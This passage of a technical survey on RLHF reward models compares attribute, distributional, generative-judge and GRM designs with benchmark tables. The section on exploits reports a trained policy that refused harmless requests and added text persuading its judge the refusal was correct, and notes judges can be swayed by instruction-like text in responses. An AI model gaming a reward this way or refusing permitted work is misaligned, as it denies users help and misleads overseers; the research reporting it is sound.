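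Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, give better evidence about how attribute heads help. They trained an ordinary scalar head and several attribute heads together on a 2-billion-parameter trunk, then optimized against this reward model on prompts from a different dataset. A larger reward model supplied the gold reward. The scalar head alone worked about as well as averaging it with the attribute heads, and both beat the reward models without attribute training. This held for reinforcement learning and for best-of-n up to n = 405. The attribute labels therefore seem to help mainly by changing the trunk, and a developer could discard the attribute heads after training.

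Training the two kinds of model separately and averaging their scores was less reliable. In best-of-n, the average did worse than an ordinary scalar model alone. Zhang, Liu and colleagues blame the weak attribute model, which had far less training data. A shortage of attribute data could also hurt designs like ArmoRM, whose score consists entirely of attribute predictions.

### What an average hides

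Attribute heads score the qualities of a response separately, but each head still outputs one number. Suppose ten annotators all rate one response 2 out of 4. For another response, five annotators give 0 and five give 4. A head trained with squared error learns to output 2 for both, because both sets of ratings average 2.

Splits like this are common. Wang, He and colleagues examined a dataset in which several people rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The ratings differed by at least 2 points for 43% of the responses, and 24% had both low and high ratings. In a second dataset, where annotators compared pairs of responses, they took opposite sides on 46% of the pairs overall but agreed completely on harmlessness for 87%.

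Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's feedback but is not an input to the reward model. Examples are the annotator's identity and, when a developer mixes helpfulness comparisons with harmlessness comparisons, the criterion used for each one. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, which helps the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need the grant.

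Suppose 80% of users value other content at 1 and grant information at 0, while 20% value grant information at 10 and other content at 0. Grant information has the higher average value, 2 compared with 0.8. But comparisons record only which answer each person prefers. Other content wins 80% of the time, so the Bradley-Terry model scores it higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. If people's ratings reflected these values, a head trained on the ratings with squared error would learn the averages and rank grant information first.

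### How comparisons add up the votes

With more than two responses, the Bradley-Terry model doesn't always follow the majority either. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if the data compare every pair equally often, the learned scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average chance of beating the others. This happens because the best-fitting scores make each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins, and a response with a higher score always has more predicted wins.

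Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | First comparison | Second comparison | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B | 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A | 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A | 0% against B | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although 60% of people prefer A to B. If C had not been in the data, A would have scored higher than B. The order of two responses can therefore depend on a third that nobody would choose over both.

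This also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% group pretends to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues use results from voting theory to show that this problem is general.

The theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can represent any set of scores. Real datasets also have far more comparisons for some pairs than for others, so the scores will only roughly follow the Borda count.

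### Three heads that predict a range

A distributional head predicts the spread of scores as well as their average. The main designs differ in how they handle a response that five annotators rated 0 and five rated 4.

A Gaussian head outputs a mean and a standard deviation. Here the best fit is a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, which puts 38% of the probability between 1 and 3, where no ratings fell. The head can represent how much people disagree, but not that they form two camps.

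A quantile head outputs a fixed set of cut-offs, such as the score that 10% of ratings fall below. For this 10% cut-off, the training loss is 0.9 times the error when the prediction is too high and 0.1 times the error when it is too low, so the average loss is lowest when a tenth of the ratings lie below the prediction. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, predicts quantiles for each attribute and combines the attributes with a gate. For the split response, the lower quantiles would be near 0 and the upper ones near 4, so this head can represent two groups of raters who disagree. Wang, He and colleagues point out that quantile heads can also produce inconsistent predictions, such as a 20% cut-off below the 10% cut-off.

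Wang, He and colleagues use a diffusion head, which assumes no fixed form for the distribution. In training, they mix a response's ratings with random noise, and the head learns to predict the noise from the mixture and the trunk's representation. To score a response, the head starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in ten steps, producing one set of 19 attribute scores. Repeating this 32 times gives a sample of possible ratings. For ordinary ranking, they average over all the sets and attributes, without a gate.

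The type of training data matters, not just the head. If the head predicts a Gaussian for each response and the scores are independent, the predicted chance that response A beats response B depends on the gap between their means divided by their combined standard deviation. A gap of 1 with a combined deviation of 2 gives a 69% chance, and so does a gap of 0.5 with a combined deviation of 1. One comparison can't distinguish these cases, but repeated ratings of the same response show the spread directly.

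### How well the diffusion head performs

Wang, He and colleagues say their main comparison uses the same data and trunk and changes only the head. The diffusion head averaged 66.2, compared with 64.1 for a quantile head and 62.3 for ArmoRM. The table lists one benchmark, RMB, separately from the other five scores.

| Head | Trunk family | RMB | Average of other five | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
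| Trunk's original single head | Llama 3 | 70.2 | 63.1 | 64.3 |
| ArmoRM | Llama 3 | 64.6 | 61.9 | 62.3 |
| Quantile | Llama 3.1 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 64.1 |
| Gaussian | Llama 3.1 | 65.7 | 66.1 | 66.1 |
| Diffusion | Llama 3 | 78.0 | 63.9 | 66.2 |

The diffusion head's lead over the quantile head comes entirely from RMB, and the two aren't compared on the same trunk, since the quantile model in the table uses a newer one. The Gaussian model, also on a newer trunk, does about as well overall. The comparison with ArmoRM uses the same trunk and ratings, and the diffusion model's lead there is much larger than the random variation from sampling. Over ten repeats, the diffusion model averaged 65.9 with a standard deviation of 0.2.

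Even so, the heads differ in capacity, which can affect accuracy. The diffusion head has about 12 million parameters, while ArmoRM's attribute layer has fewer than 80,000, plus the gate. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to judge peer reviewers' questions on effort, evidence and grounding in the paper. With the same frozen trunk, replacing small multilayer heads with transformer heads raised average accuracy from 65% to 72%. Both kinds of head made the same kind of prediction, so predicting distributions doesn't explain the gain. The study had only 572 annotated questions, but its 7-point gain is larger than the diffusion head's lead over ArmoRM. The diffusion head has not been compared with a head of about 12 million parameters that predicts the 19 averages directly, which would control for capacity.

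Two of the diffusion model's settings also suggest that its benchmark accuracy doesn't depend on an accurate distribution. The model multiplies the influence of the text by 7 when it removes noise. Without this multiplier, its samples would follow the learned distribution more closely, but its RewardBench 2 score falls from 65.6 to 57.6. Removing the noise in 100 steps instead of 10 should also follow the learned process more closely, but it lowers the score to 49.4.

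A direct check compared the head's samples with repeated human ratings. For helpfulness, the average distance between the predicted and actual distributions was 0.80 rating points. Using the dataset's overall distribution for every response gave 1.03. For correctness, the diffusion head was better on this measure (0.85 against 1.02) but slightly worse on the two other measures of distance. The head also produced separate clusters more often when people were split:

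| Human ratings for helpfulness | Share of responses with separate predicted clusters |
|---|---|
| Differ by at most 1 point | 37.6% |
| Differ by at least 2 points | 55.5% |
| Include both low and high ratings | 63.2% |

The head therefore detects some real disagreement, but it also predicts separate camps for more than a third of the responses on which people largely agreed. Wang, He and colleagues did not run this check on Gaussian or quantile heads.

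They also trained policies with reinforcement learning from the same 8-billion-parameter starting model. On MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, the policy trained with the diffusion head scored 74.8, the one trained with the trunk's original head scored 73.6, the one trained with ArmoRM scored 71.5, and the starting model scored 59.4. On the harder Arena-Hard v2, the scores were 2.0, 1.3, 1.0 and 1.0, in the same order. The diffusion head's reward was only the average of its draws, so these gains can't come from using their spread. The experiment did not track a gold reward.

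### Disagreement and the model's own uncertainty

The predicted scores can span a wide range even when people agree. If a response has only one rating in the training data, the head has to infer the spread from other responses with similar representations. Suppose the trunk gives a correct proof and a faulty one nearly the same representation. Their ratings of 4 and 0 will look like a split opinion, although every annotator would agree about each proof. GPT-4 also rated UltraFeedback, the largest dataset in ArmoRM's training mix, so part of the spread that the diffusion head learned from this mix isn't human disagreement.

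Random sampling also adds variation. The diffusion model's score on RewardBench 2 drops from 65.6 with 32 draws to 56.5 with one. More draws remove this noise but not real disagreement.

Unlike disagreement between annotators, uncertainty from limited data shrinks as the developer collects more labels. A head can predict a narrow range of scores for an unfamiliar kind of response and be wrong. Developers usually need several reward models to detect this, an approach that a later section covers.

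The distinction matters when a developer penalizes responses with a wide range of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that scoring cautiously in this way greatly reduced how often their reward model preferred jailbroken responses, in which a chatbot complies with a harmful request after a user has tricked it. These responses have a wide range because they are helpful by one criterion and harmful by another. Dorka likewise reports that a policy trained with attention to the lower quantiles produced fewer extremely poor responses.

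But the same penalty would favour the response that everyone rates 2 over the one that half of people rate 4 and half rate 0. This is sensible if 0 means dangerous, but if it only means "not to my taste", the policy will learn to write bland answers. A penalty can also hurt a minority. In the college-admissions example, the 30th-percentile score is 0 for grant information and 1 for other content, so a policy trained on that score would still leave the grant out.

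When a system has to choose a response every time, using the spread of predicted scores has brought only small gains so far. Wang, He and colleagues subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from each average score, which raised accuracy from 57.6% to 57.8% when choosing from 32 responses. But declining to judge the least certain 30% of helpfulness pairs on RMB raised accuracy on the rest from 80.8% to 88.1%. An ordinary reward model can also abstain when two scores are close, so a designer should compare the two methods before adding a distributional head.

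## Having the model write its reasons before it scores

The heads described so far turn the trunk's representation directly into numbers. A generative reward model, which researchers often call a judge, instead generates a written judgement of the response, which the developer has to turn into a reward. An implicit reward model also relies on token probabilities, but those are the probabilities of the response itself, not of new text about it.

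### From text to a number

The simplest method is to ask the judge whether a response is good and use the probability that its next token is "yes" as the reward.

Another method is to ask for a grade. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, asked the judge for a whole number from 0 to 9 and averaged the possible grades, weighted by their probabilities. If a judge gives grades 6, 7 and 8 probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the reward is 7.2. Using only the most likely grade would give 7 to many responses of slightly different quality.

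A judge can also compare two responses and answer "A" or "B". Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, get a reward for one response by comparing it with a reference response in both orders:

reward = ½ [P("A") when the response comes first + P("B") when it comes second]

If these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the reward is 0.7.

Training such a judge is close to training a Bradley-Terry model. If z_A and z_B are the scores that the last layer gives the two letters, the probability of "A" is σ(z_A − z_B). The two scores depend on both responses, however, so the judge can represent cyclic preferences. Wang, Gan and colleagues also use label smoothing, which gives the wrong letter a small target probability ε. When "A" is correct, the loss becomes

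loss = −log σ(z_A − z_B) + ε (z_A − z_B)

This loss is lowest when the judge gives the correct letter a probability of 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, the best gap is ln 9, or about 2.2, whereas the ordinary loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

With any of these methods, the judge can write out its reasoning first, and the prompt can include a rubric, or list of criteria. But reasoning first changes what the final probability means. Once a judge has written that A is better, it will almost certainly answer "A", whether A is much better or only slightly better. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes the verdict token as a transcription of a decision already made in the prose. A developer can get a graded reward by sampling the reasoning several times and using the share of samples that favour A. If six of eight do, A's reward is 0.75, but this takes eight times the computation.

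### What the design assumes

A new scalar head has to learn from the preference data which directions in the hidden representation matter, while a judge starts with what the language model has already learned about words such as "better" and "correct". This knowledge influences the judge's scores without determining them, and it helps if the model's earlier training covered the qualities people care about.

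GRAM offers some evidence for this. The model first learns to write pairs of responses to prompts, without preference labels. Wang, Gan and colleagues then trained it on 5,000 labelled comparisons of summaries. Accuracy was 56.5% without the first stage, 67.4% when the first-stage data contained no summaries, and 74.7% when it consisted entirely of summaries.

Written reasoning adds the assumption that people's values can be put into words. It is easy to write that a robot banged into a chair, but harder to write what makes a poem's rhythm work. This assumption restricts the judge only loosely, because it can still read both responses when it gives its verdict and can rely on things it didn't write down. The restriction would be strict if a separate model had to choose the score from the written reasons alone.

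The form of the reasoning also affects accuracy. *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) compares judges that cover many criteria with judges that first solve the problem themselves. Compared with ordinary reasoning, covering many criteria raised accuracy on matters of taste from 68.2% to 69.3% but lowered it on questions with a correct answer from 72.2% to 70.2%. Solving the problem first lowered accuracy on matters of taste to 65.9% and raised it on questions with a correct answer to 72.8%. A judge trained to use each style on the kind of task it suits improved on both kinds.

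### Comparisons with scalar heads

Wang, Gan and colleagues trained scalar and generative reward models from the same language models on the same preference dataset. The first column shows results on new pairs from that dataset, and the other two show results on benchmarks with different data.

| Trunk | Reward model | Familiar data | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Scalar | 68.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
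| 3B | Generative | 65.3 | 78.8 | 77.2 |
| 3B | GRAM | 70.6 | 83.6 | 81.9 |
| 8B | Scalar | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| 8B | Generative | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| 8B | GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 85.4 |

The scalar models did better than the plain generative ones on familiar data and worse on shifted data. None of these models wrote out reasons, so reasoning can't explain the difference. But the generative models read both responses together, while the scalar models scored each one alone, so the models differed in input as well as output. Part of the generative models' advantage on shifted data may come from seeing both responses, since Razin and colleagues' yes-or-no judge, which read one response at a time, generalized much like a scalar head.

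Wang, Gan and colleagues also used the models to pick the best of up to 244 responses, a shift of 4.5 nats. A reward model trained on separate preference data supplied the gold reward. With the baselines, the gold reward began to fall after about 3 nats, or roughly 54 responses, but it held up better with GRAM.

Size may matter more for generative models than for scalar ones. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared existing reward models and its own on seven benchmarks. With 7 or 8 billion parameters, the scalar models averaged 65.7% to 68.7% and the specialized generative models 57.6% to 63.4%. (The 63.4% is the average of the seven scores listed for the paper's own model, although the paper prints 64.8%.) With 32 billion parameters, the generative models averaged 70.1% to 73.0%, while a scalar model with 70 billion averaged 71.8%.

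These models had different training data and trunks. Before any reward training, the language models behind some of the generative ones already averaged 52.1% at judging responses with 7 billion parameters and 66.7% with 32 billion. Much of the apparent advantage in scaling may therefore come from the starting models. Scalar models also don't always win at the smaller size. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' tests, their judge with 8 billion parameters averaged 79.4% on five benchmarks, while a leading scalar model of the same size averaged 76.5%, although the scalar model did better on both versions of RewardBench.

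### Building rewards from rankings

In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a scalar and a generative reward model on the same 40,500 human comparisons. The generative model also learned from the annotators' written explanations. It ranked responses significantly better than the scalar model, but most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers used the probability of its verdict as a reward in reinforcement learning.

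They attribute this partly to probabilities collapsing towards 0 or 1 after the reward model reasons. Their training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If three responses beat the reference with a probability of 0.99 and a fourth with a probability of 0.01, GRPO turns these rewards into 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73, so the policy can't learn which of the first three is best.

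Wang, Zhu and colleagues instead reward each response by how many times it wins against the others, as in self-play. If the four responses have 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, GRPO turns these into 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Another version counts wins against a fixed set of "anchor" responses from a reference policy. The table shows results for 8-billion-parameter reward models and a policy that reasons before it answers.

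| Reward used for training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 |
| Scalar score | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 |
| Verdict probability after reasoning | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 |
| Verdict probability without reasoning | 35.1 | 8.0 | 50.1 |
| Wins against other samples | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes each | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 |

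Rewards based on rankings did clearly better on all three chat benchmarks. But the comparison doesn't include a scalar model whose scores were also converted to rankings, so some of the gain could come from the even spacing of the rewards. That spacing also discards information, because a ranking of four responses without ties gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins even if three of them are almost equally good.

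Comparing responses with anchors can take more judgements than comparing every pair of responses. For 16 responses and 8 anchors, it takes 128 judgements, slightly more than the 120 for every pair. With eight votes per comparison, the anchors require 1,024 judgements for a single prompt.

### Judges that reason and judges that only answer

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studies how judges perform as a policy changes, using short-story writing as the task. Its 32-billion-parameter gold judge learned from 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, in which the story with more votes counted as better. The judge agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

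The gold judge then labelled stories to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Answer-only judges learned to output the gold judge's verdict directly. Thinking judges wrote out their reasoning first, and reinforcement learning rewarded them for reaching the right verdict. Each policy repeatedly wrote two stories for a prompt and trained on the judge's choice between them.

At every size, the thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the answer-only judges did. But when the judge and the policy each had 4 billion parameters, training with the answer-only judge produced the better policy. The table gives each policy's peak gold rating on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time.

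| Judge | Answer-only | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Not trained on preferences | 476 | 542 |
| Trained | 961 | 803 |

Training raised the peak for both kinds of judge, but the policy with the trained thinking judge later overoptimized. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. By then, the policy with the untrained thinking judge had a higher gold rating, 542.

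The answer-only judge produced the higher peak in seven of eight combinations of judge and policy size. Its average lead was 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of the time. Policies trained with answer-only judges also lost less between their peak and the end of training, an average of 60 points compared with 130. For a policy with 4 billion parameters, the best answer-only judge was the largest, with 14 billion.

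A less accurate judge sometimes trained a better policy. One thinking judge's agreement with the gold judge rose from 79.2% of pairs after 250 steps of its own training to 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. Raychev and colleagues point out that the accuracy test used stories written by people, while the judge had to score stories from a changing policy.

The study can't isolate the effect of reasoning because its two kinds of judge were trained with different methods, and it has one policy run for each combination. The gold judge was also an answer-only model from the same family as the smaller judges, which may have favoured the answer-only ones. When Raychev and colleagues asked another model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42, close to an even split. High gold ratings also didn't guarantee varied writing.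 When the judge and policy both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the answer-only judge's policy at its peak opened with the same line.

Liu, Yu and colleagues got the opposite result with a gold judge that does reason. Policies overoptimized with every answer-only judge, even one with 14 billion parameters, but the gold rating kept rising with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters. These reasoning judges had been trained to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. When the researchers skipped that training, policies overoptimized with the reasoning judges too.

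When the gold judge wrote a rubric for each prompt, the large answer-only judge's agreement with the gold judge rose from 87.8 to 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect. This was slightly above the best reasoning judge's 89.3, but the policy still overoptimized. In both studies, the judges that worked best reached their verdicts the same way as the gold judge, so neither result settles whether reasoning helps.

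### Exploits and cost

The rising gold ratings in Liu, Yu and colleagues' study were misleading. When the researchers read outputs from one highly rated policy, they found that it refused harmless requests and then added text to persuade the judge that the refusal was correct. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, which a different language model judged, this 8-billion-parameter policy beat the baseline about 90% of the time. Adding rules against such text to the gold judge's prompt did not solve the problem.

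Judges are vulnerable to this kind of attack because they follow written instructions and their input includes the response. A scalar head can also be fooled, but it doesn't have to separate the developer's instructions from text in the response that imitates them.

Each score also takes more compute when the judge reasons first. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained three versions of a judge to reason at different lengths. Agreement with the gold judge rose from 79.9 at an average of 43 tokens of reasoning to 86.0 at 200 and 89.3 at 982. They used 32 GPUs for the policy and 32 for the judge, and 1,200 training steps took about 120 hours, or nearly 7,700 GPU hours. Training with a judge that compared pairs took roughly six times as long as training with one that graded single responses.

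### Whether the reasons explain the verdict

A judge can give a poor reason for a correct verdict, or a good reason that did not affect the verdict, so a reward with written reasons may be harder to interpret than it appears.

Judges often reach correct verdicts for poor reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared judges' critiques with those of human annotators. Flawed critiques accompanied 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44% of those from a specialized judge with 7 billion parameters. With only two possible verdicts, a judge can often be right by luck. These rates may be somewhat too high, since a judge might notice a real flaw that the annotator didn't mention.

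*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) broke annotators' explanations into separate points and counted how many each of 19 language-model judges recovered. The best recovered only about 40%. In one example, the user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the right response, but o3 recovered three of the four human points and o3-mini recovered none. Instead, o3-mini praised the emoji and a heading that specified fewer than 100 characters, without checking the length.

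Training a judge only on its verdicts made its reasons worse. The share of human annotators' points that it recovered fell from 25.1% to 21.1%, and the share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Wang, Liu and colleagues then changed the training so that a correct verdict received a higher reward when the reasons matched the annotators' points. With this change, the judge recovered 37.2% of the points and averaged 84.6% accuracy on two benchmarks, compared with 80.3% when trained on verdicts alone. A policy trained with this judge also scored higher on creative writing, at 69.1% against 62.0%. *Judging the Justification* (2026) uses a related method, training judges to prefer the better-supported of two judgements that reach the same verdict.

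Better reasons are useful, but they might play no part in the decision. Researchers test this by adding an irrelevant cue and checking whether the verdict and the explanation change. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that judges favoured responses labelled as new over those labelled as old, and responses credited to an expert over those credited to a language model. Their explanations did not mention the labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) tested six kinds of cue, including the author's age, gender and ethnicity, and found that judges rarely acknowledged them even when their verdicts changed sharply.

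*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) showed judges the same summaries with true, false or missing source labels. Misleading labels affected both the verdicts and the explanations. The effect shrank when the judge first wrote notes on each criterion, with quotations as evidence, and then scored the summaries from those notes without editing them. This procedure comes closer to making the reward depend on the written reasons.

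*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Mentions are also hard to detect. When one language model in that study flagged a text as acknowledging a hint, human annotators agreed only 36% of the time, though they agreed with a stronger model 80% of the time. A missing mention is therefore weak evidence that the stated reasons played no role. But someone who relied on these explanations to review a reward model would still miss the effect of the labels.

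Researchers can also examine a model's internal activations. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), which tested general language models rather than judges, predicted the final answer from these activations before the model had written any reasoning. Changing the activations could change the answer, and the model then sometimes wrote false or illogical reasoning to support the new answer.

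A judge's text can also leave out preference information that the trunk contains. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) tested 50 judges using probes, which are small models that predict preferences from a judge's activations. On RewardBench 2, the judges' verdicts were 68.4% accurate after averaging over both answer orders, while the best probe reached 90.7%. On JudgeBench, a harder test, the two were almost equal, at 54.5% and 54.8%. Such a probe serves much the same purpose as a scalar head, so where the gap is large, a developer may get a more accurate reward from the judge's activations than from its verdict.

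## Sharing a pretrained network between tasks

Most reward models for language reuse the trunk of a model trained to predict text, because preference datasets are too small to teach a network a language. This reuse assumes that features useful for predicting text also describe what people value. For example, Razin and colleagues' guarantee for explicit reward models covers an unseen answer only if the trunk already represents it in a helpful way.

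The assumption can fail if, for example, the cleaning robot's trunk was pretrained to name the objects in photographs. It will represent cups and chairs well, but it may represent a stained table and a clean one almost identically, because both are tables.

A developer can treat the trunk in three ways:

| Treatment | What training changes | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | The reward head only | The trunk already represents what people value |
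| Fine-tuned | The trunk and the reward head | The preference data can improve the trunk without damaging it |
| Jointly trained | The trunk, the reward head and heads for other tasks | What the other tasks need is also worth keeping for the reward |

### Training only the head

A frozen trunk takes little compute to use, because the developer runs it once on each response, stores the resulting vectors and trains a small head on them. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) argues that this makes experiments easy to reproduce. It also points out that a language model already computes these vectors as it writes, so scoring its responses takes almost no extra compute. This requires the policy and the reward model to share a trunk. If reinforcement learning changes the policy's trunk, a head trained on the old vectors may stop working.

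Many heads can share one frozen trunk. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) trains five linear heads, one for each dimension of a rubric, on 18,800 responses. A single pass through the trunk gives all five scores and a combined reward.

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found that a linear head on a frozen vision-language model can make a strong reward model, but that the signals the head picks up depend on which layer it uses as input and which comparisons it is trained on. Retraining on verified outputs from the policy made the reward model better at choosing that policy's best captions, even though its benchmark accuracy fell.

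### How a new head can distort the trunk

A reward head usually starts with random weights. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) showed why training the trunk at the same time as such a head can distort the trunk's pretrained features and hurt performance on out-of-distribution inputs.

Suppose the robot's trunk outputs a single number, the cups put away plus the stains removed, and people value both equally. The head multiplies this number by a weight v, so the correct v is 1. People score training rooms that differ only in their cups.

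If the trunk stays frozen, training moves v to 1. The model then scores stains correctly, even though it never received a label for one. If the trunk can change too, training also adjusts c, the trunk's weight on cups. Both updates depend on the same error, and with very small steps c² − v² stays constant. Training stops when c × v = 1. The trunk's weight on stains stays at 1 throughout, because no training room produces a gradient for it.

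| Treatment | Starting v | Final v | Final c | Learned value of a cup | Learned value of a stain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen trunk | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned | 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuned | 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1 | 1.82 |
| Head first, then fine-tuned | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every row fits the training rooms perfectly, so the training loss can't reveal the error. The last row shows the remedy Kumar and colleagues recommend, training the head on the frozen trunk before letting the trunk change.

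A general version provably holds for two-layer linear networks. As the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, the frozen trunk's error on shifted data becomes negligible compared with the fine-tuned trunk's. This is true at every moment of training, so stopping fine-tuning early doesn't help.

They also tested the idea on image classification, with six familiar test sets and ten shifted ones:

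| Treatment | Accuracy on familiar images | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen trunk | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head first, then fine-tuned | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Fine-tuning did better than the frozen trunk on the two shifted sets that closely imitate the training images. It could also do better when the pretrained features were weaker. In one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images further than those of shifted images, as the theory predicts, but only slightly (0.0188 against 0.0167). Training the head first made both movements about 18 times smaller.

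### Keeping the language head

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, looked for the same problem in preference learning and proposed a different remedy. Their Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) keeps the original language head and adds a reward head that reads the same hidden representation. Both heads train together:

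loss = (1 − α) × L_reward + α × L_reg

L_reward is the Bradley-Terry loss. L_reg is a text-generation loss that discourages the trunk from discarding what it needs to write. Yang and colleagues tried three versions and settled on the simplest, which only raises the probability of the preferred response:

L_reg = −log σ(β log π(chosen response | prompt))

In the paper, β is 0.1 and α is 0.01. For a long response, the text loss is close to −β log π, a tenth of the ordinary text-prediction loss. Raising the log probability of the chosen response by 1 lowers the total loss by about 0.001, while a comparison that the model can't decide contributes about 0.69. But the gradient from the Bradley-Terry loss shrinks once the model ranks a pair correctly, while the gradient from the text loss doesn't.

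Yang and colleagues motivate the method with a game in which the reward model must fit the comparisons while an adversarial policy searches for responses that score highly. Solving for the best such policy produces text-generation losses for a policy that the reward defines. Because that policy is hard to compute, they replace it with the separate language head, so the derivation doesn't guarantee that the method works.

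Reward models built on a language model with 2 billion parameters were tested on new pairs from the training source and on two datasets whose distribution differed from the training data.

| Training pairs | Reward model | Familiar data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen trunk | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Fine-tuned | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
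| 40,000 | Frozen trunk | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Fine-tuned | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen trunk | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Fine-tuned | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

Fifty times as much data raised the frozen model's accuracy on familiar pairs by only 1.6 points, so the representation limited its performance. Another trunk or layer might allow much higher accuracy, as the probes in *Opening LLM Judges* suggest.

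The evidence for distortion is weaker here than in the image experiments. With 8,000 pairs, fine-tuning did worse than freezing the trunk on HHH-Alignment and tied with it on MT-Bench. With more data, fine-tuning did better on both. The use of LoRA in these runs may matter, because it trains small added matrices instead of all the trunk's weights, which already limits how much the trunk can change.

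The table also compares unequal heads. GRM's default head has two layers and about a thousand times as many weights as the linear head of the fine-tuned baseline. On RewardBench, Yang and colleagues also tested GRM with a linear head, which makes a fairer comparison:

| Trunk | Training pairs | Fine-tuned | GRM, linear head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 40,000 | 64.5 | 69.5 |
| 2B | 400,000 | 68.2 | 71.5 |
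| 7B | 40,000 | 68.2 | 78.3 |
| 7B | 400,000 | 76.3 | 79.5 |

GRM still scores higher in every comparison, so the larger head can't fully explain its advantage. More than half of the 10-point gain in the third row comes from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 57.9% to 82.5%. But accuracy on those questions was erratic, ranging from 43.6% to 79.7% under small changes to the ordinary loss with the same trunk and data.

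The text used to train the language head also matters when data are scarce. With 400,000 pairs, general pretraining text worked about as well as the preferred responses. With 40,000 pairs, pretraining text gave an HHH-Alignment score of 74.5, compared with 78.7 for the preferred responses and 70.3 for the fine-tuned baseline.

### GRM under optimization

Yang and colleagues then had a 7-billion-parameter gold model label 20,000 pairs, trained proxy reward models on those labels, and optimized against each proxy. In best-of-n sampling with n up to 405, the gold reward levelled off or fell under some baselines after a KL divergence of about 4 nats. With 7-billion-parameter proxies, the gold reward reached about 1.5 under GRM but only 0.5 under the ordinary reward model.

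Reinforcement learning was a harder test, especially without a KL penalty. Under the baselines, the gold reward began to fall early in training while the proxy reward kept rising, but under GRM both rose together. When the researchers flipped 25% of the labels, overoptimization got worse for most baselines, but GRM's gold reward still peaked above 1.0 and didn't decline significantly. In GPT-4o's comparisons of the final policies on 100 prompts, the GRM policy won 68% of the time with the smaller reward models and 73% with the larger ones.

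The gold model comes from the same Mistral family as the larger proxies. If a method keeps a proxy close to its pretrained trunk, the proxy might agree with the gold model partly because they share an origin. The results with the smaller proxies are more reassuring because those proxies use a Gemma trunk.

### Values that come with the trunk

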